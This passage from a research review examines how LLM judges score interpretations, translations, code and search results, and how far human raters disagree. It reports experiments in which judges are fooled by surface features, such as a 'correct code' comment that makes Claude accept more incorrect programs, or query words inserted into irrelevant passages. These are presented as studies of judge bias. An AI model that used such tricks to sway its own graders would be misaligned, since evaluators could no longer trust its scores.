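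A much simpler measure did better. Ermakova and colleagues marked the words that carry the double meaning in human translations, then checked whether a new translation contained any of them. 60% of the professional translations passed, as did 51% of DSGT's and 44% of the literal ones, the same order as in the human judgments. This test does check for wordplay, but it wrongly fails a good pun that none of the human translators thought of.

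### Literal translations of novels

Novels are a less extreme test, because a literal translation usually loses some of the effect rather than all of it. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin et al., 2026), 15 keen readers compared published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine translations. Two readers judged each of 386 pairs of passages, which were about 300 words each, and they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgments. LiTransProQA, a method in which an LLM judge answers a list of questions about a translation, gave the machine versions a higher score than the human ones (0.996 to 0.920). Its scores correlated slightly negatively with the readers' preferences (τ = −.12).

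The comparison was unfair, so this is weaker evidence against the judge than it looks. The machine translations came from a system of AI agents that had used a modified version of LiTransProQA to review and revise its own drafts, so a near-perfect score on a similar set of questions is unsurprising. But two trained translation metrics that the system hadn't used also scored the machine versions higher, so the revision process probably isn't the whole explanation.

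It is also unclear how much literalness mattered. One machine translation has "his legs refuse obedience", where the human translator wrote "your legs won't do what they're told to". A reader found the first version understandable but not quite right. Readers mentioned literal wording in six of the 17 guesses that correctly identified the machine version. But readers who preferred the human translations mostly praised their smoothness, clarity and natural wording, which a translation can lack for many reasons besides literalness.

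*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) measures literalness directly, in 54 languages. Machine translations were more literal than human ones, though recent language models have narrowed the gap considerably. When language models edited human drafts, they tolerated literal wording, reversing the priorities of professional editors. Editing is a different task from scoring, but a model that leaves a literal phrase unchanged presumably doesn't treat it as a flaw. The same models made their own translations less literal with each revision, so they can evidently depart from the source's wording when the task requires it.

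Some judges do well on literary texts. According to *M-Prometheus* (2025), GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 excelled at evaluating machine translations of book excerpts, while Prometheus 2, an open-source judge, was close to random. But the test included only machine translations, so it could not have revealed a preference for them over human ones.

### Answers that look right

If a judge treats a suitable format as correctness, a response can gain marks just by looking like a good answer. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared two ways to have a language model analyze collections of documents. One used a single prompt. The other led the model through steps such as uncovering assumptions, looking for what was missing and challenging its own conclusions. The collections contained 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and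 defense policy.

Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, favored the structured analyses by 16% to 32%, and judges from two other model families favored them by somewhat smaller margins. Of four experts who didn't know which method had produced each analysis, two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and factually disciplined, one preferred the structured version for its depth, and one saw no meaningful difference. The model judges scored the structured analyses highest for revealing assumptions, but the experts who preferred the single-prompt version said these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

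Without any scoring criteria, the judges preferred the structured version 96.2% of the time. The paper presents this as proof that the bias is intrinsic and not a product of the rubric. The result does show that the rubric wasn't necessary for the preference. But calling the preference a bias means measuring it against the experts' judgments, and four experts who disagree with one another are a weak standard. A judge also can't account for what a surgeon finds obvious unless someone tells it who the analysis is for.

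The LLM judges here rewarded analyses for stating what the documents left implicit, which also fits badly with the idea that LLM judges generally dislike inference. The judge in the teacher-interview study penalized something close to this in excerpt 693. The difference may come from the task, the criterion, or the newer judges being much stronger models.

Computer programs allow a cleaner test because a program is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect programs in five languages from beginners' programming contests. They made six kinds of edits that didn't affect what the programs did, then asked LLM judges whether each program solved its task. One of the judges was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that Han and colleagues used. Averaged over the four languages in the paper's main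 results, it accepted these shares of the programs:

| Edit | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 21% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 82% | 37% |
| A comment that an expert wrote the program | 63% | 20% |
| Variable names replaced with 24 random letters | 71% | 31% |
| An extra function that the program never uses | 65% | 22% |
| A comment that a beginner wrote the program | 53% | 14% |
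| Comments describing the wrong task | 47% | 15% |

Adding a two-word comment to programs made Claude accept almost twice as many incorrect ones. Claude also accepted more of the correct ones, so it became more lenient but no better at telling the two apart. Random variable names had a similar but smaller effect, even though they make a program harder to read. Claiming that an expert had written the program had almost no effect, and some other surface edits made Claude harsher.

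Having Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before deciding helped a little. The edits then changed its accuracy on incorrect Python programs by 4.1 percentage points on average, down from 8.4. But it also accepted only 64% of the unedited correct programs, down from 80%.

The form of an interview interpretation can suit the task more or less well, even without a comment declaring the interpretation correct. In the teacher-interview study, one of Qwen's printed interpretations begins "The speaker is trying to express that", which echoes the instruction to the models. Gemini and Command R+ each have a printed interpretation written in the speaker's own voice, such as Gemini's "Please describe the specific, observable student behaviors". The judge ranked Qwen first and these two last. With only two printed examples per model, this match between form and rank may well be a coincidence. Rewriting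 the same interpretations in the third person and scoring them again would show whether the form mattered.

People can be at least as sensitive to presentation as LLM judges. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), an LLM judge found a smaller advantage for the treatment group's essays than human raters who saw them with their formatting. A judge especially swayed by structure would be expected to find a larger advantage. The paper adds that people count presentation as part of quality, so the human ratings can't show how the essays would score without it.

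### Passages that repeat the question

Search engines provide the most direct test of shared vocabulary. Researchers need to know whether a passage answers a query, and a passage can easily repeat the query's words without answering it. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) noticed that passages LLM judges wrongly accepted often contained many of the query's words. For GPT-4, these passages contained an average of 80% of the query's words, compared with 69% for passages it correctly rejected.

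To test whether the query's words alone were responsible, they inserted a query into 100 random English words and asked the judges to rate the result from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). With a short prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these nonsense passages a 3. Such errors were less common with two longer prompts, one asking for an explanation and the other asking how useful the passage would be for a report. GPT-4o was highly resistant to these errors, especially with the nonsense passages. Most of the nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, made more serious errors with real but off-topic passages than with nonsense, perhaps because the real passages at least read like possible answers.

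This experiment shows that repeated words can be enough to fool a judge, but not how the judge weighs words against meaning. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the two. They took passages that both people and the judge had rated irrelevant, and added a single sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentences were as follows:

| Added sentence | Answers the query | Repeats its words | Ratings from 0 to 3 |
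|---|---|---|---|
| "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan" (shortened) | Yes | No | Mostly 1 or 2 |
| "The terms goldfish and grow are shown together" (shortened) | No | Yes | Above 0 for some judges, mostly 0 for Qwen |
| "do goldfish grow" | No | Yes | Often 3, and mostly 3 for Gemma |

The judges were four small open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Gemma rated the useless sentence about word grouping much like the real answer, and it rated most passages perfectly relevant once they contained the whole query. A reader who gave these ratings would be relying almost entirely on matching words. Qwen mostly distinguished the useless sentence from the real answer, and repeating the query had fairly little effect on Qwen's or Mistral's ratings.

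Because the judges rarely gave the real answer a 3, Yu and colleagues also conclude that they undervalued it. That seems too harsh. On the scale that Alaofi and colleagues print, a 3 is for a passage dedicated to the query, and a 2 is for one whose answer may be "hidden amongst extraneous information". One good sentence in front of an irrelevant passage fits the description of a 2, so only the 1s were too low.

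The same study found that shortening a passage while keeping its meaning consistently lowered its rating. The judges therefore penalized short texts, but for their length rather than for saying less. A one-sentence interpretation that says nothing can be just as long as one that captures the speaker's point, so this penalty wouldn't distinguish them.

Some experiments have found judges harder to fool in this way. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that inserting queries or keywords had little or no effect on two relevance judges. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, found that models that reason before answering judged better than other models but were still biased. Sensitivity to wording therefore depends heavily on the judge and the prompt, so a result for Gemma or GPT-4 is weak evidence of how Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads an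 interview.

Good overall agreement with people doesn't rule the problem out either. Alaofi and colleagues found that judges with higher agreement tended to be harder to fool, but the short prompt did badly on the inserted queries despite its high agreement. Ordinary test sets may contain too few passages that have the right words but the wrong meaning.

Yu and colleagues' design would also work for interviews. If an interviewer says "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one interpretation could be "The interviewer is taken aback", which captures the meaning in almost entirely different words. Another could be "The interviewer says that a lot is right", which reuses the words but gets the meaning wrong. A judge that relies on surface alignment should prefer the second. A literal judge should reject both, and a judge that understands the remark and accepts licensed inferences should accept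 only the first.

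## Whether language models read more literally than people

A simpler explanation for the low scores of excerpts 693 and 86 is that language models are bad at working out what people mean, so an LLM judge misses inferences that are obvious to a human rater. The teacher interviews are evidence against a broad version of this explanation, because language models wrote all the interpretations in Han and colleagues' study, including "The interviewer is astonished by how much". At least one model could therefore draw the inference that the judge marked down.

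That doesn't clear the judge itself, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't one of the five models that wrote interpretations. "Models read literally" can also mean three different things. A model may be unable to draw an inference, it may be able to but not do so unless prompted, or it may draw the inference and still refuse to give credit for it. Each of these would produce the same low score for excerpt 693. They would differ only if someone asked the judge other questions about "oh my god, that's a lot":

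| | Asked what the interviewer meant | Asked to look for implied meaning | Asked to score "astonished" for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot infer | Misses the astonishment | Misses it | Low score |
| Does not infer by default | Misses it | Finds it | Low score |
| Infers but does not credit | Finds it | Finds it | Low score |

Han and colleagues asked only the last question. Experiments on other material have asked the other two, often with people as a baseline.

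### Finding the implied meaning

Kang gave 20 people and two small commercial models the same 36 remarks, each with a short context and two interpretations to choose from. People chose the intended interpretation 92.1% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 86.1% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 80.6%. The differences between people and models weren't statistically significant, and GPT-4o-mini scored about two items below the human average. Gemini got all 15 literal items right but only 14 of the 21 with an implied meaning.

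Some of these errors are debatable. Both models did worst on sentences like "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", where the expected answer is that she didn't paint it, but Kang acknowledges that the sentence has other plausible readings. The prompt also explained what an implicature is, so the experiment shows what the models can do when told to look for implied meaning, not what they do by default.

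A harder test comes from Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, who gave eight models multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. Some questions used short scenarios written for the purpose, and others used longer dialogues from television comedies. On the English dialogues, the results were as follows:

| | Humor | Irony | Broken maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten native speakers | 66% | 85% | 79% |
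| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 48% | 47% |
| Average of all eight models | 42% | 54% | 53% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than the native speakers in every column. Its humor score may be slightly too high, because the right answer was always the original punchline from *The Big Bang Theory*, and the model may have learned the scripts in training. To reduce this risk, the researchers changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes, but they kept the wording of the dialogue.

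Cao and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type and found that models' errors were more often literal than people's. For irony in Chinese, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of the human ones. But the human figure is only three of 20 errors, and the model figure pools eight models, several of them small. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fits this pattern less well. It got only 5% of the questions about ironic English remarks wrong for any reason, while people took such remarks literally 6% to 7% of the time.

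Real conversation seems to be harder to interpret than scripted dialogue. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 implicatures from recorded telephone calls, which are probably the closest material in these experiments to an interview transcript. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays golf near home. People recognized 78% of these implicatures. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognized 60%, and the other leading models did worse than chance. The gap was smaller on short invented exchanges, where people recognized 91% and GPT-5.4 with thinking switched on recognized 81%.

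The scoring may have widened the gap between models and people. A model had to rate the implied belief as more likely true than false, while a person had to rate it above their own average for the survey. In half of the survey's main items, the speaker later took the implicature back. Those items would have lowered the person's average, so a lukewarm rating could count as recognition.

The same experiment gives a reason to distrust high scores on "some". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted every "not all" conclusion even when the researchers removed the remark it came from. One of these conclusions was "Not all places nail them for tax", which is likely to be true whatever the speaker said. A model may accept it because it is plausible, without inferring anything from the speaker's words.

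### Conditionals

Read literally, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" leaves open whether you get the money if you don't mow. Most people take it to mean that you don't. By contrast, in "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven," the pizza is there whether or not you're hungry.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of sentence on 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the critical items, the condition was false. For example, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but the lawn hasn't been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money. People gave the expected "no" more than 88% of the time. They gave the expected "yes" to questions like the one about pizza only 57% of the time, so there was little consensus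 on those answers.

Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to the literal truth conditions. Another of the twelve, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the expected answer to 11% of the lawn questions and 3% of the pizza questions. Morosi and colleagues conclude that models default to the literal reading when it competes with an enriched one. But eight other models treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave the expected answer to 97% of the lawn questions but only 17% of the pizza questions. These models added an inference even where it didn't belong, which is a different error from reading too literally.

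The question may also have encouraged literal answers. "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?" is about what her words support, much like a faithfulness prompt. Someone who replied that her words don't settle the matter would be right about their literal meaning but wouldn't have given the expected answer. GPT-5 may have recognized what Mary implied and still treated the question as being about something stricter.

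Presuppositions provide a clearer case of models inferring more than people. Azin and colleagues asked 120 people and four models to rate, from 0 to 7, how likely it was that someone owned a wetsuit, had a sister and so on, given a conditional sentence that took it for granted. GPT-5 rated the wetsuit a 6 in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit", the same rating it gave when the condition was that Jack is a scuba diver. People gave much lower ratings when the condition had nothing to do with the possession, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash gave higher ones, averaging about 6.9. People's highest average was only about 5.4, for a common possession with a relevant condition.

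Azin and colleagues think that GPT-5 was reacting to the word "her" without considering whether liking coffee has anything to do with wetsuits. They may be right, but the high rating is defensible because the instructions said to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable, and a reliable speaker who mentions "her wetsuit" presumably knows that Sara has one. People seem to have relied instead on how common wetsuits are. On this task, people were more reluctant than GPT-5 to accept what the speaker took for granted.

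The quality of a model's explanations was a poor predictor of how closely its ratings matched people's. Qwen2.5-7B's ranking of the sentences was the closest to the human ranking, with a correlation of .38 when the sentences came with some context, but its reasoning met only 39% of the items on the study's checklist. GPT-5's reasoning met 63%, but its ratings had no significant correlation with the human ones. An LLM judge that explains its scores well may therefore be no closer to human raters than one that explains them badly.

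### How much the question matters

A failed test is weak evidence that a model can't make an inference, because the same model may pass when asked in a different way. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested small, older models on 60 pairs of words such as "good" and "excellent". If someone says "The movie is good", a listener may infer that it isn't excellent. The Qwen2 models looked almost incapable of this inference when Cho compared the probabilities they assigned to the two continuations. But when Cho showed them both conclusions in a prompt and asked which one followed, some scored almost perfectly.

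Models did worse when the prompt showed one conclusion at a time, which is how a judge usually sees an interpretation. Even a high score here doesn't show that a model would be a generous judge, because the scoring records only which conclusion the model favors. A model can favor "The movie is not excellent" while judging that neither conclusion follows.

If models are literal only by default, telling them to look for implied meaning should help. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tried this with a building task. Three models, the directors, each see one side of a Lego structure and tell a fourth, the builder, what to do. The researchers told the builder either to read the messages "at face value" or to consider how well they fitted Grice's maxims, or gave no advice on interpretation. The table shows how many percentage points of the structure the group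 added over 20 turns, with GPT-4.1-mini as the builder and a tool for trying out moves:

| Instruction to the builder | Directors: GPT-4.1-mini | Directors: GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Read at face value | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Consider Grice's maxims | 8.7 | 8.4 |

When GPT-4.1-mini played the directors, the builder did about as well without advice as when told to read literally, and better when told to reason about the speaker. VanderHoeven and colleagues infer that the builder was a literal listener by default. When GPT-5.4-mini played the directors, advice about Grice made almost no difference (p = .74), perhaps because the directors' messages were clearer and the builder had less to infer.

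This is weak evidence that models read literally by default. The improvement from 5.8 to 8.7 was barely significant (p ≈ .05) and was one of several comparisons. Without the tool, the same advice changed the group's result from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 0.1, though that difference could easily be chance. No people played the builder, so the experiment can't show whether a human listener would have been less literal.

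Training can also change the default. *PragReST* (2026) describes a method that shifted a model's preference from the literal to the intended reading without human-labelled examples or a stronger model to copy, which suggests that the model already had some ability to find the intended reading. The preference can also shift too far. People readily infer "not all" from "some" but rarely infer "not hot" from "warm", and *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) warns that a model pushed towards implied meanings in every case may start making both inferences.

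### "Some" after a longer think

The best evidence that a model can draw an inference and then withdraw it comes from *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which kept each model the same and varied only how much it reasoned before answering. In a typical item, the model reads the remark "Some boys play" and has to decide whether, in the speaker's view, not all of them do.

With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models interpreted "some", "or", or both more literally. GPT-5's share of pragmatic answers also fell between its lowest and highest effort settings, by 20.6 percentage points for "some" and 18.8 for "or".

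Kou and colleagues then looked for the point where the answer changed. When they stopped Qwen3-8B after 128 tokens of reasoning, it gave the "not all" reading 37.2 points more often than with no reasoning. After 1,024 tokens, it gave that reading 21.8 points less often than without reasoning. Cutting off the model's full-length reasoning at successive points and forcing an answer showed the same rise and fall. The model apparently accepts "not all" at first and then rejects it, presumably after checking what "some" strictly means. A forced answer isn't direct evidence of what the model would otherwise have concluded at that point, but this pattern is hard to explain if the model can't make the inference.

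Models mostly got better at inferences that depend on context when they did more reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. The astonishment in excerpt 693 and the frustration in excerpt 86 are also inferences of this kind, so there's no reason to expect a judge to mark them down more harshly just because it reasoned for longer.

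Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the most informative result for judging. More reasoning raised its pragmatic readings of "some" by 21.2 points when a yes/no question asked what the speaker meant. But it lowered pragmatic readings by 5.1 points for "some" and 15.6 for "or" when a three-way question asked whether the conclusion followed from the sentence. This pattern would be expected if the model distinguishes what a speaker meant from what a sentence supports, although the two formats also differ in other ways. A judge with a faithfulness prompt gets a question closer to whether the conclusion follows from the sentence.

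### Judging compared with producing

An LLM judge only has to recognize a good interpretation, not produce one. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) examined whether models that do one well also do the other well. It tested 14 models on the same items, both as "speakers" that had to produce an appropriate answer and as "listeners" that had to judge whether an answer was appropriate.

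One task used questions and prompts with a false presupposition, such as an untrue political claim. As a speaker, the model had to reject the presupposition, and as a listener, it had to judge whether someone else's answer did. Mistral-7B rejected only 2% of the false presuppositions in one dataset but judged just over 30% of the answers correctly. This gap is weak evidence that the model is better at judging, because the listener prompt stated the false presupposition, while the speaker had to notice it unaided. The listener also chose from three labels, so random guessing would have done about as well.

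The second task was about choosing words that fit what everyone takes for granted, as in "the sun" rather than "a sun". Models acted as speakers by filling a gap with one of two words, and as listeners by judging whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Most did better as listeners here, Qwen3-14B by 56 percentage points. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose the right word every time but judged sentences correctly only 86% and 82% of the time.

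A third task, on logical deduction, had mixed results. GPT-4.1 was 28 points worse at judging conclusions than at completing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge, but only 5% of its verdicts were in a format the researchers' software could read, so the score is weak evidence about its logical ability.

Success at judging didn't reliably predict success at doing the task, even on the same item. In one dataset, GPT-4o itself rejected the false presupposition in 97% of the cases it judged correctly and in only 3% of those it misjudged. But on the word-choice task, it picked the right word for 64% of the items it judged correctly and for all of the items it misjudged.

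A model that interprets well may therefore not recognize good interpretations when it acts as a judge. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that a strong model can use a form correctly and still misjudge it in someone else's sentence. Sieker and Zarrieß recommend checking a judge on each task separately. Their experiment didn't include implicatures and used one prompt per task, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for interviews.

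### Which explanation fits the teacher interviews

Inability is the least likely explanation for excerpt 693. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same year as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came close to human performance on Kang's implicatures, and "oh my god, that's a lot" is an easy case. Inability is more plausible for excerpt 86, where the reader has to work out what "it" was from a natural conversation. Models did worst on this kind of material.

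The judge's explanations suggest, though not strongly, that it recognized the astonishment but withheld credit because it applied the criterion as excluding it. In both cases it objected that the interpretation went beyond the words, not that the interpretation was wrong. But this wording is formulaic, and a judge that had missed the implied meaning could have used it too.

None of the three explanations accounts for the undeserved high scores, which a literal reader wouldn't have given either. Weak pragmatics could explain at most half of the asymmetry.

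Whether newer models close the gap depends on the test. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that the larger of its five models were closer to people's interpretations than the smaller ones, and Gemini 3.5 Flash has since scored higher than native speakers on the English comedy dialogues. Longer reasoning may also shift newer models toward literal readings less than it did older ones, at least in one family. On the three-way question, more reasoning cut "not all" readings by 38 points in Qwen3-32B but by only 1.2 points in the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.8-27B. On the telephone conversations, though, Llama 3.3 70B from 2024 did better than GPT-5.4. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the remaining gaps may already be smaller.

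A more capable judge would still mark down excerpt 693 if it read the criterion as excluding inference. A researcher could check this by asking the judge what the interviewer meant before showing it any interpretation to score. If the judge answers "astonished" and then gives "astonished" a 2, replacing it with a model better at pragmatics probably won't help.

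## How far human raters agree on what is implied

People often disagree about what a speaker implied, but the comparisons so far have mostly measured LLM judges against people as if they agreed. When raters split, their average score can represent a view that none of them holds, so an LLM judge that departs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

### Why careful readers disagree

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the successor to the textual entailment challenges. Raters read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, sorted the sources of disagreement on this task into ten categories under three headings: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and annotator behavior. *From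 Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) uses much the same scheme and counts differences in background knowledge under annotator behavior.

Raters can disagree about a single remark because they know different context, read the speaker more or less charitably, or understand the instructions differently. Suppose they must decide whether "Some of the students passed" supports "Not all of the students passed". A rater who has read the previous page of the transcript may know that the teacher is only halfway through the marking, and reject the inference. Another may assume that the teacher chose the word "some" carefully, and accept it, while a less charitable rater may think the teacher was speaking loosely. If the instructions ask only whether the interpretation is "supported", one rater may take that to mean stated and another to mean suggested.

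Expertise can help or hurt a rater's judgment. Someone who has worked in a school knows that "PD" stands for professional development, which a rater must know to understand excerpt 710. But they may also know that many teachers dread PD, and this could lead them to hear a complaint that the speaker never made.

Clearer instructions can settle what "supported" means, but they can't tell a rater how carefully a particular teacher was speaking.

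### Disagreement that survives more raters

If raters disagreed only because some were careless, their ratings would scatter around one value, and adding raters would make that value clearer. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs, using a slider that ran from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

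For each pair, they fitted one model with a single bell curve and another that could use several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. In about 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed a substantial second cluster. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and about whether "confess that" guarantees the truth of what follows. Most pairs had only one cluster, but where there are two, averaging hides the disagreement and can produce a rating that nobody chose. If half the raters choose 40 and half choose 0, the mean is 20.

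Raters disagreed more when they had more context. In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 when they saw whole sentences and 0.56 when they saw a full paragraph. In one example, most people thought that boating might or might not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that picnicking was ruled out, while a smaller group stayed neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that context leads people to draw more inferences about what the writer means, and that these inferences differ from person to person.

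Longer texts are also more tiring, which could by itself increase the variance. The evidence for separate clusters was no stronger with paragraphs than with sentences. Higher variance would still be a bad reason to hide the transcript from raters, because people who see only "Because it gave me a negative" may agree only because they all lack the context.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. The pairs came from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. The larger panels often overturned the old majority, in 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Three examples show how differently the extra labels could turn out:

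| First sentence (shortened) | Second sentence (shortened) | Original five labels | New hundred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety. | 3 follows, 2 neutral | 50 follows, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. | She is listening to music. | 3 follows, 2 neutral | 7 follows, 93 neutral |
| Adrin's hands are cocking a pair of pistols. | Adrin is preparing to fire. | 2 follows, 3 neutral | 94 follows, 5 neutral, 1 contradicts |

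Five raters were too few for the headphones and pistols examples, and even a hundred did not settle the parachute example. A separate group of people also provided 100 more labels for each of 200 pairs from each dataset. The two groups' majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs, so even panels of a hundred sometimes reached different verdicts on contested pairs.

Panels for interview research are much smaller. In the teacher-interview study, three raters scored each output. If 60% of competent readers would accept an interpretation, the majority of a three-person panel will reject it about 35% of the time. Another three raters could therefore easily have scored a borderline interpretation differently.

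### Several acceptable ratings from one person

A single rater can also reasonably consider more than one rating correct when the criterion allows several interpretations. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "rating indeterminacy". Most rating forms allow only one answer, so a rater who finds two acceptable has to pick one and leaves the other unrecorded. The alternative is to ask raters for a response set, meaning every rating they would accept.

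Suppose ten people and two LLM judges, each run ten times, label the interpretation "Not all of the students passed". These numbers are invented:

| | Accept only "supported" | Accept both labels | Accept only "unsupported" | Forced choice: supported / unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 / 2 |
| Judge A | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 / 8 |
| Judge B | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 / 2 |

Judge A accepts the same labels as the people do, but when both labels seem acceptable, it picks "unsupported" and they pick "supported". A researcher who sees only the last column will conclude that Judge A reads too literally and that Judge B is perfect. Comparing response sets reverses this ranking. Eight people out of ten would accept "supported" and eight would accept "unsupported", and the same is true of Judge A's runs. Only two of Judge B's runs would accept "unsupported", so its results don't reflect the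 doubt that most people have.

The researchers describe tie-breaking with a sensitivity parameter:

β = P(the response set includes the positive label | the forced choice was the negative label)

With "supported" as the positive label, β is 0 for the human raters here because neither of the two who chose "unsupported" would also accept "supported". Judge A would also accept "supported" in six of the eight runs where it chose "unsupported", so its β is 0.75.

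The experiments tested nine commercial models as judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge in the teacher-interview study, on 11 rating tasks that included the relevance, fluency and factual consistency of texts. The judges broke ties very differently. For the fluency of summaries, their estimated β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. When Guerdan and colleagues used judges to filter outputs and estimate how common a property was, those chosen by forced-choice agreement with people performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In one case, a common agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

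The datasets contained only forced choices by human raters, so these results depend on an assumption about which other ratings people would have accepted. The researchers simulated those ratings, trying values of β across the range they had measured in the judges. The experiments therefore show how much damage different tie-breaking could do, but not how often people and judges break ties differently.

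The researchers recommend writing instructions that remove the indeterminacy where possible, and collecting response sets where it isn't. A team that already has forced choices can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample to estimate the conversion between them. In the experiments, 100 items were enough to do this and recover most of the benefit. Response sets take raters more effort because they have to consider every option instead of stopping at the first good one.

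Excerpt 693 may also have scored low because Han and colleagues' procedure didn't let the judge mark more than one label as acceptable. The judge chose "some is faithful" and couldn't add that "all is faithful" would also be acceptable. If it had accepted both labels, its disagreement with the raters would have been partly about which of the two to prefer.

### Teachers comparing interpretations

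Scores may also be an awkward way to ask people about meaning. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) instead gave experts three comments on the same source and asked them to pick the one whose ideas differed most. Their material is similar to the teacher interviews. Eleven math teachers and two language models commented on four classroom transcripts, explaining what the students' remarks showed about their understanding. Ten other math educators then made 640 odd-one-out choices. In a second task, seven English teachers made 458 such choices about feedback on student essays.

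The researchers compared each method's choices with the experts' using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

| Method | Math comments | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all three | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Better of two topic models | 0.619 | 0.476 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

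Word overlap was useless for scoring the math comments because the experienced teachers who wrote them hardly repeated the transcripts' wording. The comments' average BLEU score against the transcripts was 0.0004 out of 1.

The LLM judges' scores seemed to depend more on ideas than on style. When the researchers rewrote two casual comments in formal language, the similarity scores from five older text-comparison models rose by 17% to 82%, while GPT-4.1's score rose by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2%. The test used only one pair of comments, but it is some evidence against the idea that LLM judges in general respond mainly to surface features.

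GPT-4.1 was closer to the experts on comparisons they found easy than on those they found hard (distances of 0.49 and 0.58 for math, and 0.36 and 0.56 for essays). Nam and colleagues conclude that the judge falls short of experts and should help with sorting rather than replace human review. This advice is sensible, but the math results don't show how far short the judge falls. Equal probabilities for three comments are √(1 − √(1/3)) ≈ 0.650 away from a distribution that puts everything on one comment. The baseline was 0.650 with no measurable variation, so all the expert votes on each set of three must have gone to the same comment. Probably only one expert judged each set, so some of GPT-4.1's apparent errors may be choices that another math teacher would have made.

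### One judge, two panels

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows that an LLM judge's agreement with humans can depend greatly on which humans are asked. The study uses 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, an older benchmark in which three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The scores given by Qwen2.5-32B had an average correlation of .55 with the experts' scores and .04 with the crowdworkers'.

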